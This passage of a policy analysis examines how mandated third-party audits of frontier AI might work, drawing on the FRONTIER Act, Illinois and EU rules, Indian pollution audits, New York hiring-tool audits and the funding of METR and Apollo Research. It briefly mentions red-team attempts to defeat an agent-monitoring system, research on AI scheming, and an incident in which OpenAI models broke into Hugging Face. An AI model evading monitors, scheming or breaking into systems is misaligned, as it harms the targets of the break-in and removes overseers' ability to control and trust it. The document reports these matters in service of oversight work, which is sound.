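On 15 September OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told lawmakers that the company supported parts of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, called the bill the most complete federal framework yet for such checks and expects it to create a competitive market of verifiers. Because Lehane endorsed only "parts" of the bill, it is unclear whether OpenAI accepts the licensed verifier, by far the more intrusive of the two duties.

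Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, called the bill a meaningful step but argued that oversight begins too late without records made at the time of the events and truly independent verification. An auditor who arrives in November to check a decision from May does depend on records made in May. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns more generally that it is notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. This matters mainly for the verifier, who must weigh a model's benefits against its risks without an agreed way to measure either.

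The June draft that preceded the bill drew objections from both safety groups and opponents of pre-emption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats also opposed it. The July bill is narrower, so some of these complaints may no longer apply. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, still called it "not perfect" and only a first step.

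The bill is unlikely to pass in this Congress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that it was referred to two House committees the day it was introduced. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of those bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Duball wrote at the end of that month that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. If both chambers don't pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

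### What pre-emption would do to state demand

Under federal pre-emption, Congress can bar states from regulating a subject, and courts will then refuse to enforce state rules on it. The accord cannot pre-empt state law because it is a voluntary agreement, but the FRONTIER Act could. According to a summary from Trahan's office, the act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States would keep their general laws, their rules on how people use AI, their protections for children and their own purchasing rules. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue under the federal act.

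The effect on evaluators depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws. To continue the invented Illinois figures, suppose eight developers each pay $1 million for a yearly audit, and auditors pass 15 percent of that to outside technical experts. Suppose also that five of the eight are very large and each pay a verifier $4 million a year, of which verifiers pass on 30 percent because judging safeguards takes more testing.

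| Outcome | Yearly spending on audits and verifiers | Share reaching evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits go ahead, no federal law | $8 million | $1.2 million |
| Congress displaces them and requires no audit | $0 | $0 |
| Congress displaces them with a compliance audit only | $8 million | $1.2 million |
| Congress passes the FRONTIER Act as introduced | $28 million | $7.2 million |

The second outcome is plausible. The White House has proposed a legislative framework that would displace state AI laws and create no new regulatory bodies, according to the summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A law like that would leave the accord as the main American source of demand for audits.

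Even the FRONTIER Act could reduce demand for a while. If Congress enacted it on 1 July 2027 and the ban on state rules applied at once, developers would not need the Illinois audit in January 2028, and their first federal audit would not be due until July 2028. The date when they would have to hire a verifier is less certain, because that duty begins only a year after the under secretary licenses a verifier with capacity to take on a client. Developers would therefore not have to hire a verifier when none is available, a problem they could face with auditors in Illinois. But an administration that disliked the scheme could license nobody, and the states would have lost the power to fill the gap. The compliance audit avoids this risk because its date is fixed.

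The sponsors justify pre-emption by arguing that developers need one clear standard. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Peters contrasted the bill with a "fifty-state patchwork". At present, the three state laws require nearly the same documents, and only Illinois requires an audit. That could change quickly. If New York passed S. 10373 and California revived its audit clause, a developer might need three auditors a year under three sets of accreditation rules, and much of the extra money would pay for repeated work.

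Opponents of pre-emption can point out that states have passed laws while Congress has not, and that Illinois required an audit when the White House would only ask for one. If Congress removes the state duties, evaluators and the public will depend on a single federal regulator to write good rules and enforce them. The bill's opt-in for state attorneys general partly addresses this concern, because they could sue a developer that skipped its audit even if the federal government did nothing. But they could not license a verifier or write a stricter framework rule.

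## What earlier audit mandates produced

No frontier developer has yet completed a yearly audit under the new rules, so the evidence on the effects of such a requirement comes from other fields. The best evidence is a randomised trial of pollution audits of factories in India. New York City's bias audits of hiring software and the EU's audits of large online platforms are closer to AI, but nobody has tested them by experiment.

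### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an annual environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, and the report went to both the factory and the state regulator. This is the client-pays model. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues knew of no audit market that worked differently when they wrote *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

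The court had tried to prevent abuse by limiting each audit team to 15 plants a year, barring firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and letting the regulator decertify auditors that filed inaccurate reports. Regulators, auditors and factories all still told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant, with three visits and laboratory tests, cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800 at the time), but factories reported paying 24,000 on average, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

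The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover a real audit and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges measured a random 20 percent of the readings again, without warning and typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
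- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

| | Plant chose its auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Average fee | 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29 percent | about 5 percent |
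| Airborne particle readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73 percent | 39 percent |
| Airborne particle readings that the checkers found there | 19 percent | 14 percent |
| Plants that submitted an audit for 2010 | 64 percent | 70 percent |

Where plants chose their own auditors, 7 percent of audits reported airborne particles above the limit, while the checkers found them above it in 59 percent of cases. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, although auditors still reported too many particle readings just under the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it.

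Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants they were assigned to than at the plants that had hired them. The reform therefore did not work just by attracting more honest auditors.

The plants with assigned auditors also became cleaner. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the other group, mostly because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty plants account for part of that gap, which shrinks to 0.11 if the top 1 percent of readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, and the reductions came from the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the regulator's habits, since honest reports changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them. It warned a plant of closure or had its utilities cut off in more than 70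 percent of cases where the plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where the excess was under half.

### Which change did the work

The researchers introduced the four changes as a package and had too few plants to test each one, so the trial cannot separate their effects. It is good evidence for the whole package, but weak evidence for payment from a central pool alone.

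Reported pollution at the treated plants had been falling through the first year as they cleaned up, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. This timing suggests the bonus made auditors more truthful, although the researchers did not randomise it. The repeat measurements may also have mattered, since auditors whose work had recently been checked became more accurate even at plants outside the scheme.

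For the rest, Duflo and colleagues rely on economic reasoning. If a pool pays the auditors but plants still choose them, plants will look for a lenient one. If a regulator assigns auditors but the fee is too low, the auditors cannot afford to measure anything. Repeat measurements have little effect while a reputation for leniency still wins clients. If fees rise but no one checks the work, auditors could keep the extra money or pass part of it back to the client.

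By this reasoning, the Illinois ban on fees that depend on the result does not remove the biggest temptation, because the developer still decides whom to hire next year. The EU Code's ban on financial dependence goes further, but signatories still choose their evaluators.

Credit rating agencies are large and have reputations to protect, so they are a useful comparison with Gujarat, where small audit firms and weak supervision could explain the false reports. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, which compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

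The reform did not noticeably increase the number of audits. About 70 percent of the treated plants submitted one each year, much as before the trial, even though the regulator could close plants that failed to submit. Some of the missing plants had closed or were arguably exempt. Spending per audit nearly doubled, but the researchers had raised the money for the pool themselves, so the trial does not show whether factories would have accepted a levy to fund it. A pooled industry fund for AI testing would need developers to accept such a levy.

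Duflo and colleagues estimate that the scheme cost an extra $1,300 per plant and that the benefit of cleaner air and water was $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. They observed the scheme for only two years, and checkers and auditors might have learned to collude if it had run longer.

### Hiring software in New York City: how many audits

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check each tool for race and sex bias every year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or up to $547,500 a year.

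The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and the employer decides whether it does, so two employers using identical software can reach opposite conclusions. The city keeps no central collection of audits, so counting them requires searching company websites.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students looked through the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the resulting uncertainty "null compliance". An employer with no published audit may not use such a tool, may think its tool is exempt, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit it prefers to keep private.

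Later counts were not much higher. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) put the number of companies with audits at around 25 in September 2024 and reported that some employers had avoided the tools altogether. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report says that more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants, which often includes automated screening. They could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, so employers that had complied once often seem not to have published again.

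Published reports undercount the audits sold, however. Several auditors told interviewers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues think lawyers may have advised this because federal regulators and rejected applicants who sue could use a bad result as evidence, and clients may see that as a greater risk than the city's fine.

This makes the public record misleading in a different way than in Gujarat. Each published audit may be accurate, but together they make the tools look fairer than they are. Auditors said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fail the usual rule of thumb for discrimination, yet only nine of the 386 results that Wright and colleagues collected failed it. Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one failing result in 53 percent of their larger sample of audits, so employers were not hiding every failure.

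### Why employers could ignore the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law by responding to complaints, but an applicant can rarely know that an employer has wrongly decided it is exempt. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit that called this enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the comptroller's staff made test calls to complain, 75 percent went to the wrong place. An IT company's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the city had received two complaints in two years. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, where the state's auditors found at least 17.

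Suppose an audit costs $20,000, an invented figure. An employer that cared only about the fine would buy one if it saw more than about a 4 percent chance of paying the $547,500 maximum. With two complaints in two years, few employers would have put the chance that high. The city has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells these audits, so it benefits if employers believe enforcement will improve.

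### A fixed metric and a cheap product

The city's rule specifies what an auditor must calculate. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and a tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an "impact ratio" of 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

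Many tools score candidates instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, which can miss serious bias. Suppose 50 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. If the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those 20, no woman gets an interview. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, warned before the rule was final that the median measure could not reliably detect bias. They worked at Holistic AI, a company that sells audits. The city kept the measure, and Holistic AI later produced about a fifth of the published reports that Gerchick and colleagues found.

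The rules on data were looser. An auditor could pool data from several employers that used the same tool, so an employer's published audit might include few or none of its own applicants. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that all applicants with missing data belonged to a single group, and 28 percent if they were distributed like the known applicants. Auditors could also use "test data" where real data was too scarce. At least one generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which cannot show how the tool treats real people.

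Selling these audits was probably a small business. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditors, so the 44 reports average four per auditor over about 16 months. Holistic AI and DCI had about nine each, and BABL AI had about seven. Unpublished audits would add to these totals, but their number is unknown.

Since the New York law required only a table of ratios, sellers had good reason to produce it cheaply. The audit firm Eticas built an automated "lite" version of its main auditing software for the law. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), it promised compliance "at a fraction of the cost of manual auditing services." This approach is reasonable and lets small employers comply, but each audit brings in less money to pay for staff who could notice what the ratios miss.

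Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the law for *Auditing Work*. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and software vendors, and the interviewees disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The law gave auditors only the job of producing the report, so the auditors who wanted to help clients reduce bias had to sell that as a separate service. That would bring in revenue but weaken an auditor's independence if it had to judge its own advice in the next year's audit.

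### Large platforms under the Digital Services Act

Companies have less room to avoid audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), because the European Commission designates the very large platforms and search engines that must be audited. Article 37 requires each one to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, as *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) explains. The auditor judges whether the company has met all its obligations under the DSA, including assessing the risks that its service creates for society.

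Some of the DSA audits went to a different kind of firm than the New York audits did. The accounting firm EY audited Pinterest and Google, and *Auditing Work* notes that the management consultancies offering DSA audits were not doing the New York ones. This may be because checking a company against a long list of legal duties resembles the compliance work that big firms already do, while a small specialist can calculate an impact ratio.

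The customers are also concentrated. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) cites audit reports on nine services: the App Store, Facebook, Pinterest, Snapchat, YouTube, and Google's search, maps, shopping and app store. Five companies own these services, and Google alone owns five of the nine. An auditor that lost Google as a client would lose much more than one report. Evaluators of frontier models will also face this problem.

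The audit report has to describe what the auditor examined, the method and the main findings. It ends with an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", according to the text of Article 37 quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). An honest auditor with minor complaints can use the middle option to criticise a platform without failing it, but so can an auditor that wants to keep the client. The DSA has no routine repeat measurements like those in Gujarat, so readers cannot tell from an opinion alone which kind of auditor wrote it.

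The DSA avoids New York's narrow metric, but auditors then have to find methods for very broad questions. *Doing Audits Right?* discusses how they should sample content and judge whether it is legal. If one post in 10,000 is illegal, a random sample of 1,000 posts has about a 90 percent chance of containing none. An auditor could therefore accurately report finding no illegal posts on a platform that has billions of posts and hundreds of thousands of illegal ones. A better audit might sample the places where illegal posts are likely, but the result would no longer measure how common they are. The auditor also needs lawyers to decide what is illegal in each country.

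The standard for an opinion is "a reasonable level of assurance", which in financial auditing means high but not absolute confidence. Its meaning is unclear when nobody has agreed on how large a sample should be. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a related difficulty in Britain, where the Online Safety Act requires an expert's report before the regulator, Ofcom, can order certain services to scan private messages. A government-funded research group had examined tools for detecting child abuse images in encrypted systems and found that nobody could audit them effectively. Ofcom could therefore have to obtain a report on a technology that experts don't yet know how to examine.

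### How far the comparison with frontier AI goes

Coverage is easier to check under frontier AI rules than under New York's hiring software law. Training computation and revenue mostly determine who is covered, so a missing Illinois audit would stand out. The EU Code's similarity exemption leaves more to the company's judgment, but a signatory that claims the exemption must justify it to the regulator, which a New York employer does not have to do.

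The Gujarat reform is much harder to copy in frontier AI. It drew on 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, and more firms wanted the work than the trial could use. A regulator that needed someone to study loss of control in frontier AI might find only two qualified evaluators, one of which already worked for the developer. Random assignment would make little difference with so few to choose from. Repeat checks would also be much less effective. If eight developers each bought one audit a year, checking 20 percent would cover one or two audits, too few to show whether an auditor was lenient or just unlucky.

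Duflo and colleagues expect auditors in a concentrated market to care more about their reputations. The market for frontier AI testing is small, and METR or Apollo Research would lose a great deal if someone exposed a false report. But Duflo and colleagues add that recent US financial history suggests reputation is not enough without regulatory oversight. They also suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn a client's affairs, as it would at a frontier developer, though a longer assignment also gives the auditor more time to become friendly with the people it examines.

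Honesty is harder to measure without settled standards. In Gujarat, the auditor and the checker sampled the same pollutants at the same outlet with the same technology, so a large gap between their readings was suspicious. Two teams that test a model for cyberattack skills may get different results because one wrote better prompts or gave the model better tools. A bonus for matching the second team's results would reward both teams for running the same familiar tests and penalise an evaluator that found something new.

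Agreed standards would make the comparison fairer, but auditors are divided about them. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 professionals and experts in AI assurance (a broad term for auditing and testing AI systems) for *Going pro?*. Some wanted technical standards to make their work clearer and more consistent, while others felt that in practice standards limited both the process and its results. New York's median measure supports the second group, since it was clear and consistent but still limited the audits.

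The regulators also differ in how often they impose penalties. About 10 percent of the plants in the Gujarat trial had their electricity or water cut off as a penalty in the year before it began. Neither the EU's AI Office nor Illinois has a comparable record with frontier developers. If a developer doubts that a bad report will have consequences, a more truthful auditor may produce better information without making the model safer.

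Frontier models also change quickly, which could make a yearly audit out of date within weeks. But tests of a model can be easier to repeat than checks of a factory's emissions. The factory's smoke is gone by the time a second checker arrives ten days later, while a developer can keep an exact copy of the model the first team tested. A second team could then run the same tests on that copy, provided the developer also saved the surrounding safeguards and settings and gave both teams the same access.

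## How METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators respond to paid demand

Auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly after a reform stopped factories from choosing and paying them. Frontier AI evaluators also face a temptation to go easy on clients who choose and pay them, and METR and Apollo Research have responded in opposite ways. METR refuses payment from developers and is funded mostly by donations, while Apollo asks developers to pay a market price and has become a for-profit company.

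### METR: donations and free model use

METR's donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the AI Security Institute. According to its website, METR earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. METR's *Updates* report commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, for work that includes risk assessments and investigations of AI incidents.

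In the invented Illinois figures, all evaluators together would earn $3.6 million a year, so METR's commitments equal almost 20 years of that revenue. The money may have to last several years, but METR has little financial need to sell compliance work.

METR says it does not take payment from developers because independent funding lets it pursue the research it finds most promising and helps keep its results accurate. In a 2025 fundraising post, Barnes, METR's founder, connected the policy to METR's role in judging developers' arguments that their models are safe. If a developer paid METR, METR would have a financial reason to find that developer's argument convincing.

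METR has also tightened its rules on donations. In 2025 it would still accept gifts from individual employees of AI developers if the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses any donation made by a frontier company's employees or at their direction. Its success in raising money from other donors probably made this easier.

The companies still give METR valuable free access to their models, for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026 and used up about $600,000 worth of free credits in three weeks. Staff were slow to notice, partly because their own experiments routinely use so many credits. Barnes listed free access among METR's conflicting incentives, since a company could withdraw it.

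Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks independence even without fees. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks accountants' independence rules would probably bar METR from examining Anthropic, and adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there. The criticism of the social ties is fair, but a paid evaluator hiring from the same small community would have the same ties and also take a fee. Anthropic's power to revoke METR's authority is a better argument for legal mandates than against METR, because a law can at least stop a developer from turning away every outside evaluator.

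### Why METR said it was not an auditor

In 2024 METR publicly clarified that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and did not claim to provide meaningful oversight. It described its early tests of those models as informal pilots or research collaborations. It had signed non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody formally expected the results to affect a release. For GPT-4, it could not fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) and never saw the final version.

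METR said then that its priority was the science of evaluation, and that whether it did more third-party testing would depend partly on whether governments required such testing and whether they preferred to do it themselves. Governments have since begun to require it, and METR now does far more testing, but donors are paying for the growth. In 2026 it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release, and reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports four times. Its staff also spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

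These are risk assessments, which an Illinois audit does not require. METR could in principle do that audit, even without a fee, but it would need to learn auditing standards and assign scarce staff to check paperwork. Its free evaluations may reduce demand for paid compliance evaluations, since a developer that can use METR's to satisfy the EU Code does not need to buy one from Apollo.

### Apollo Research: a company with a product

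Apollo Research began in 2023 as a project under Rethink Priorities, a charity that acted as its fiscal sponsor, meaning it lent the new group its legal status. In its founding announcement, Apollo asked for donations to close a $1.4 million gap in its first-year budget and offered to help policymakers draft auditing rules, before audits were mandatory.

In January 2026 Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. It cited "quickly growing market demand" for its safety research and evaluations, which it doubted a nonprofit could serve at scale (Apollo Research, 2026). It expected this demand to keep growing as AI becomes more capable and riskier, and did not name any law as a cause. The new company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at the price set by an outside firm's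 valuation.

Apollo has two commercial lines. It evaluates models for frontier developers and generally asks clients to pay fair market value, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). A separate product team builds Watcher, a tool for companies whose staff use AI coding agents. Watcher can block dangerous actions in real time, such as leaking a password, and lets security staff review what agents did earlier. Investors led by the venture firm 50Y paid for the product work through a seed round, an early sale of shares. Philanthropy still supports Apollo's governance work and some of its research.

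Neither the announcement nor the norms give revenue figures, so it is unclear whether testing or Watcher brings in more. But Apollo no longer plans for testing to be its main source of growth. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes evaluations as the "second priority" of its research on scheming (AI systems covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend). The researchers now mainly want to predict whether future models will scheme, because tests of today's models cannot show this. They still regard evaluation campaigns as central to this work, since they need to see how behaviour varies between models.

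Apollo has adopted several safeguards for its new form:

- It refuses work if the pay depends on the result.
- Outside its evaluation contracts, it takes no grants or investment from organisations whose models it tests or expects to test.
- Staff with a financial interest in a developer stay out of that developer's evaluation.
- One of its three board seats goes to a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. A second such seat will follow if the board grows to six.

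The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. One mission director in three, or two in six, can argue for the mission but can't win a vote alone, so the safeguard depends on the seats' other powers. Apollo says it is working on further mechanisms. The ban on investment from developers is stronger, although it does not mention venture funds that own shares in both Apollo and a developer. The published norms set no limit on how much of Apollo's income may come from one client.

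### Firms that want to sell the Illinois audit

The Illinois audit appeals to a different kind of seller. AIQA Global is an AI governance and assurance company whose co-founder and chairman, James Malackowski, comes from the business of valuing intellectual property. In a July 2026 newspaper column, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, he and Chase Malackowski, the company's chief technology officer, argue that the Act requires an audit from a profession that doesn't exist, with no licence, registry or disciplinary board (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026).

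The column argues that large accounting firms can hire technical staff but will struggle to fit knowledge of frontier models into a method that meets auditing standards. It says evaluation labs have the technical depth but test models instead of certifying compliance, and many have research relationships with the developers. The Act forbids a financial interest between auditor and developer, which a joint research project need not create, so the column overstates the law when it calls these relationships "the one arrangement the statute forbids".

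The column's analysis would suit a new company that was neither an accounting firm nor an evaluation lab, though the column doesn't offer an audit for sale or quote a price. Its best historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, which an insurance investigator founded in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products. Fires cost insurers money, so testing had customers without a law like the Illinois Act. AIQA Global, by contrast, is looking at a market that the legislature created.

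### How much demand the law has caused

Developers invited outside testers well before any rule required it. OpenAI had Apollo test its o1 model before release in 2024, and in 2025 Apollo ran evaluations for "all major labs", according to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*. The o1 work cannot have been done to comply with any of the rules adopted since 2025. Some of the 2025 work may have been, because the EU Code came out in July and its duties began to apply in August.

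Meta refused to sign the Code, yet it gave METR access to its most capable internal models in early 2026, before the AI Office could fine anyone. Legal pressure therefore explains little of that decision, although Meta may have wanted to look cooperative while regulators were deciding how strict to be. Companies can also give access more readily than money, so Meta's decision is weak evidence of whether it would have paid.

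Accidents also create demand. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which runs on a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI had commercial reasons to want an outside account of the incident even without regulatory scrutiny.

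| Seller or tester | Work | Who pays | Is the law the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Evaluations and reviews for developers | Donors | Not a purchase; some of the access came before the rules |
| METR | Advice to the AI Office | The regulator | Yes, since the EU Act gave the AI Office the task |
| Apollo Research | Evaluations for developers | Generally the developer | Not in 2024; unclear since August 2025 |
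| Apollo Research | Watcher | Companies that use coding agents | No |
| Redwood Research | Investigation after the Hugging Face break-in | Largely a donor | Probably not |
| AIQA Global | Possible Illinois audits | Developers, from 2028 | Yes, but there are no sales yet |

The unclear cases will stay unclear while contracts are confidential. Better evidence would be a contract that cites the Code, or an increase in the typical test's length from a few days towards the Code's example of 20 business days. A sudden increase in orders after August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to fine, would also help, but the Hugging Face break-in only weeks earlier could have caused the same increase. The AI Office could make the comparison from its Model Reports, which record the access and resources that evaluators received.

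### Staff, security, secrecy and liability

Paid mandates would bring evaluators money, but also costs that are not much lower for small evaluators. The largest is probably staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team. Krywko quotes him in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* as saying that a role without a counterpart "can't be audited". Barnes wrote that METR has to compete directly with developers for talent, and that because of pay at AI companies, fundraising was limiting its hiring. METR's *Careers* page now advertises base salaries competitive with those of top AI labs.

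METR's website lists 25 technical staff. In the earlier illustration of the EU duty, a developer that claimed no exemptions would need 320 team-days of testing a year, or about seven people if each team has five. METR's whole technical staff could serve three or four such developers, with no time left for research. Six METR employees already work inside Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). More money from a mandate would at first mostly raise salaries and move people between employers, because training new specialists takes years.

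Evaluators must also pay for security, since their access to unreleased models makes them attractive targets. Two months after the theft of METR's key, attackers who seemed to be after frontier model access probed its public systems and tried to phish its staff. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but an outside researcher reported a flaw through which METR had accidentally exposed some confidential test data. METR then hired a security lead, planned to add a full-time engineer and bought more help from a consultancy. The stolen credits alone were worth two tests at the $300,000 price assumed in the Illinois examples.

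Developers will also want proof that evaluators are secure. METR has a SOC 2 Type I certification, which covers security controls at a single point in time. In late 2025 Apollo was working towards SOC 2 Type II, which covers them over a period, and two international standards. If a state adopts accreditation or registration for auditors, that would add another fixed cost.

Confidentiality also limits how evaluators can assign staff. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels, the strictest of which is siloed within the organisation. Apollo starts every new project at its highest level. An evaluator working for two competitors may have to keep its teams apart, so a specialist who has learned how OpenAI trains its models may be unavailable for a test at Google. These barriers soon become a problem for an organisation with a few dozen staff. Confidentiality can also affect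 what evaluators publish. METR showed its account of the security incidents to several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes in response. This isn't alarming, because the account concerned METR's own systems, but a paid evaluator would have an additional reason to accept a client's wording.

Liability is harder to estimate. The Illinois Act sets penalties only for developers, but the lead auditor must sign to certify the results. If a developer passes its audit and a disaster follows, victims or investors may also sue the auditor. A large accounting firm has insurance and lawyers for this. An organisation of 20 people might decide that a $1 million audit isn't worth the risk, or sell only narrow tests with a letter that limits what the client may claim based on the results. The FRONTIER Act bill would protect evaluators from lawsuits, but only if they are licensed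 verifiers, and it is not law.

### An example: 60 percent of revenue from one developer

Suppose an evaluator has an income of $5 million (all figures here are invented). Developer A pays $3 million of that (60 percent) for testing, developer B pays $1 million, and donors give $1 million. Developer A now wants to use the evaluator for its outside evaluation under the EU Code and also hire it for the Illinois audit for $1 million.

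The EU Code requires an evaluator with no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory. A practical check is to ask what would happen if developer A left. The evaluator would lose $3 million and would have to dismiss more than half of its staff unless it quickly found a replacement. It would probably fail the independence requirement, even if contract terms protected its conclusions.

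Reducing A's share of the evaluator's income is difficult. The Code sets no limit, but if the AI Office chose 15 percent, the evaluator would need a total income of $20 million to keep A's $3 million, so its other income would have to rise from $2 million to $17 million. If its other income stayed the same, it could take only about $350,000 from A. Selling a product to companies that don't develop frontier models would help, which is one advantage of Apollo's Watcher. But if A bought the product too, that money would presumably count towards A's share.

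Illinois bars a "financial interest" between the evaluator and A, but the Act does not define the term. If it means ownership, loans and similar stakes, the evaluator meets the requirement. Under a stricter reading, expecting $3 million a year in testing fees would count as an interest in A's success. The narrow reading seems more likely, because the Act expressly allows fees.

The evaluator has a second problem in Illinois, whatever its share of revenue. A promises outside tests in its framework, and the auditor must check whether A kept that promise. The evidence is the evaluator's own report, so as auditor it would be judging its own work. The requirement to follow generally accepted auditing standards may rule this out even if the ban on financial interests does not.

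Readers of the audit might never learn about the 60 percent, because the Illinois General Assembly's text covers the conflicts of interest of the people who worked on the audit but does not expressly require the firm to disclose its own dependence on a client. If the evaluator takes the job, A's payments rise to $4 million out of $6 million, or 67 percent, and the evaluator's position under the EU Code gets worse.

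The two rules catch different problems, as a few variations show.

| Evaluator's link to developer A | EU Code | Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent of income | Probably fails | Probably passes, if it does not audit its own tests |
| 10 percent of income | Probably passes | Passes on the same condition |
| No fees, but free use of A's models for other research | Unclear, as this could be operational dependence | Probably passes |
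| A small shareholding in A | Unclear, as a small stake need not create dependence | Fails |

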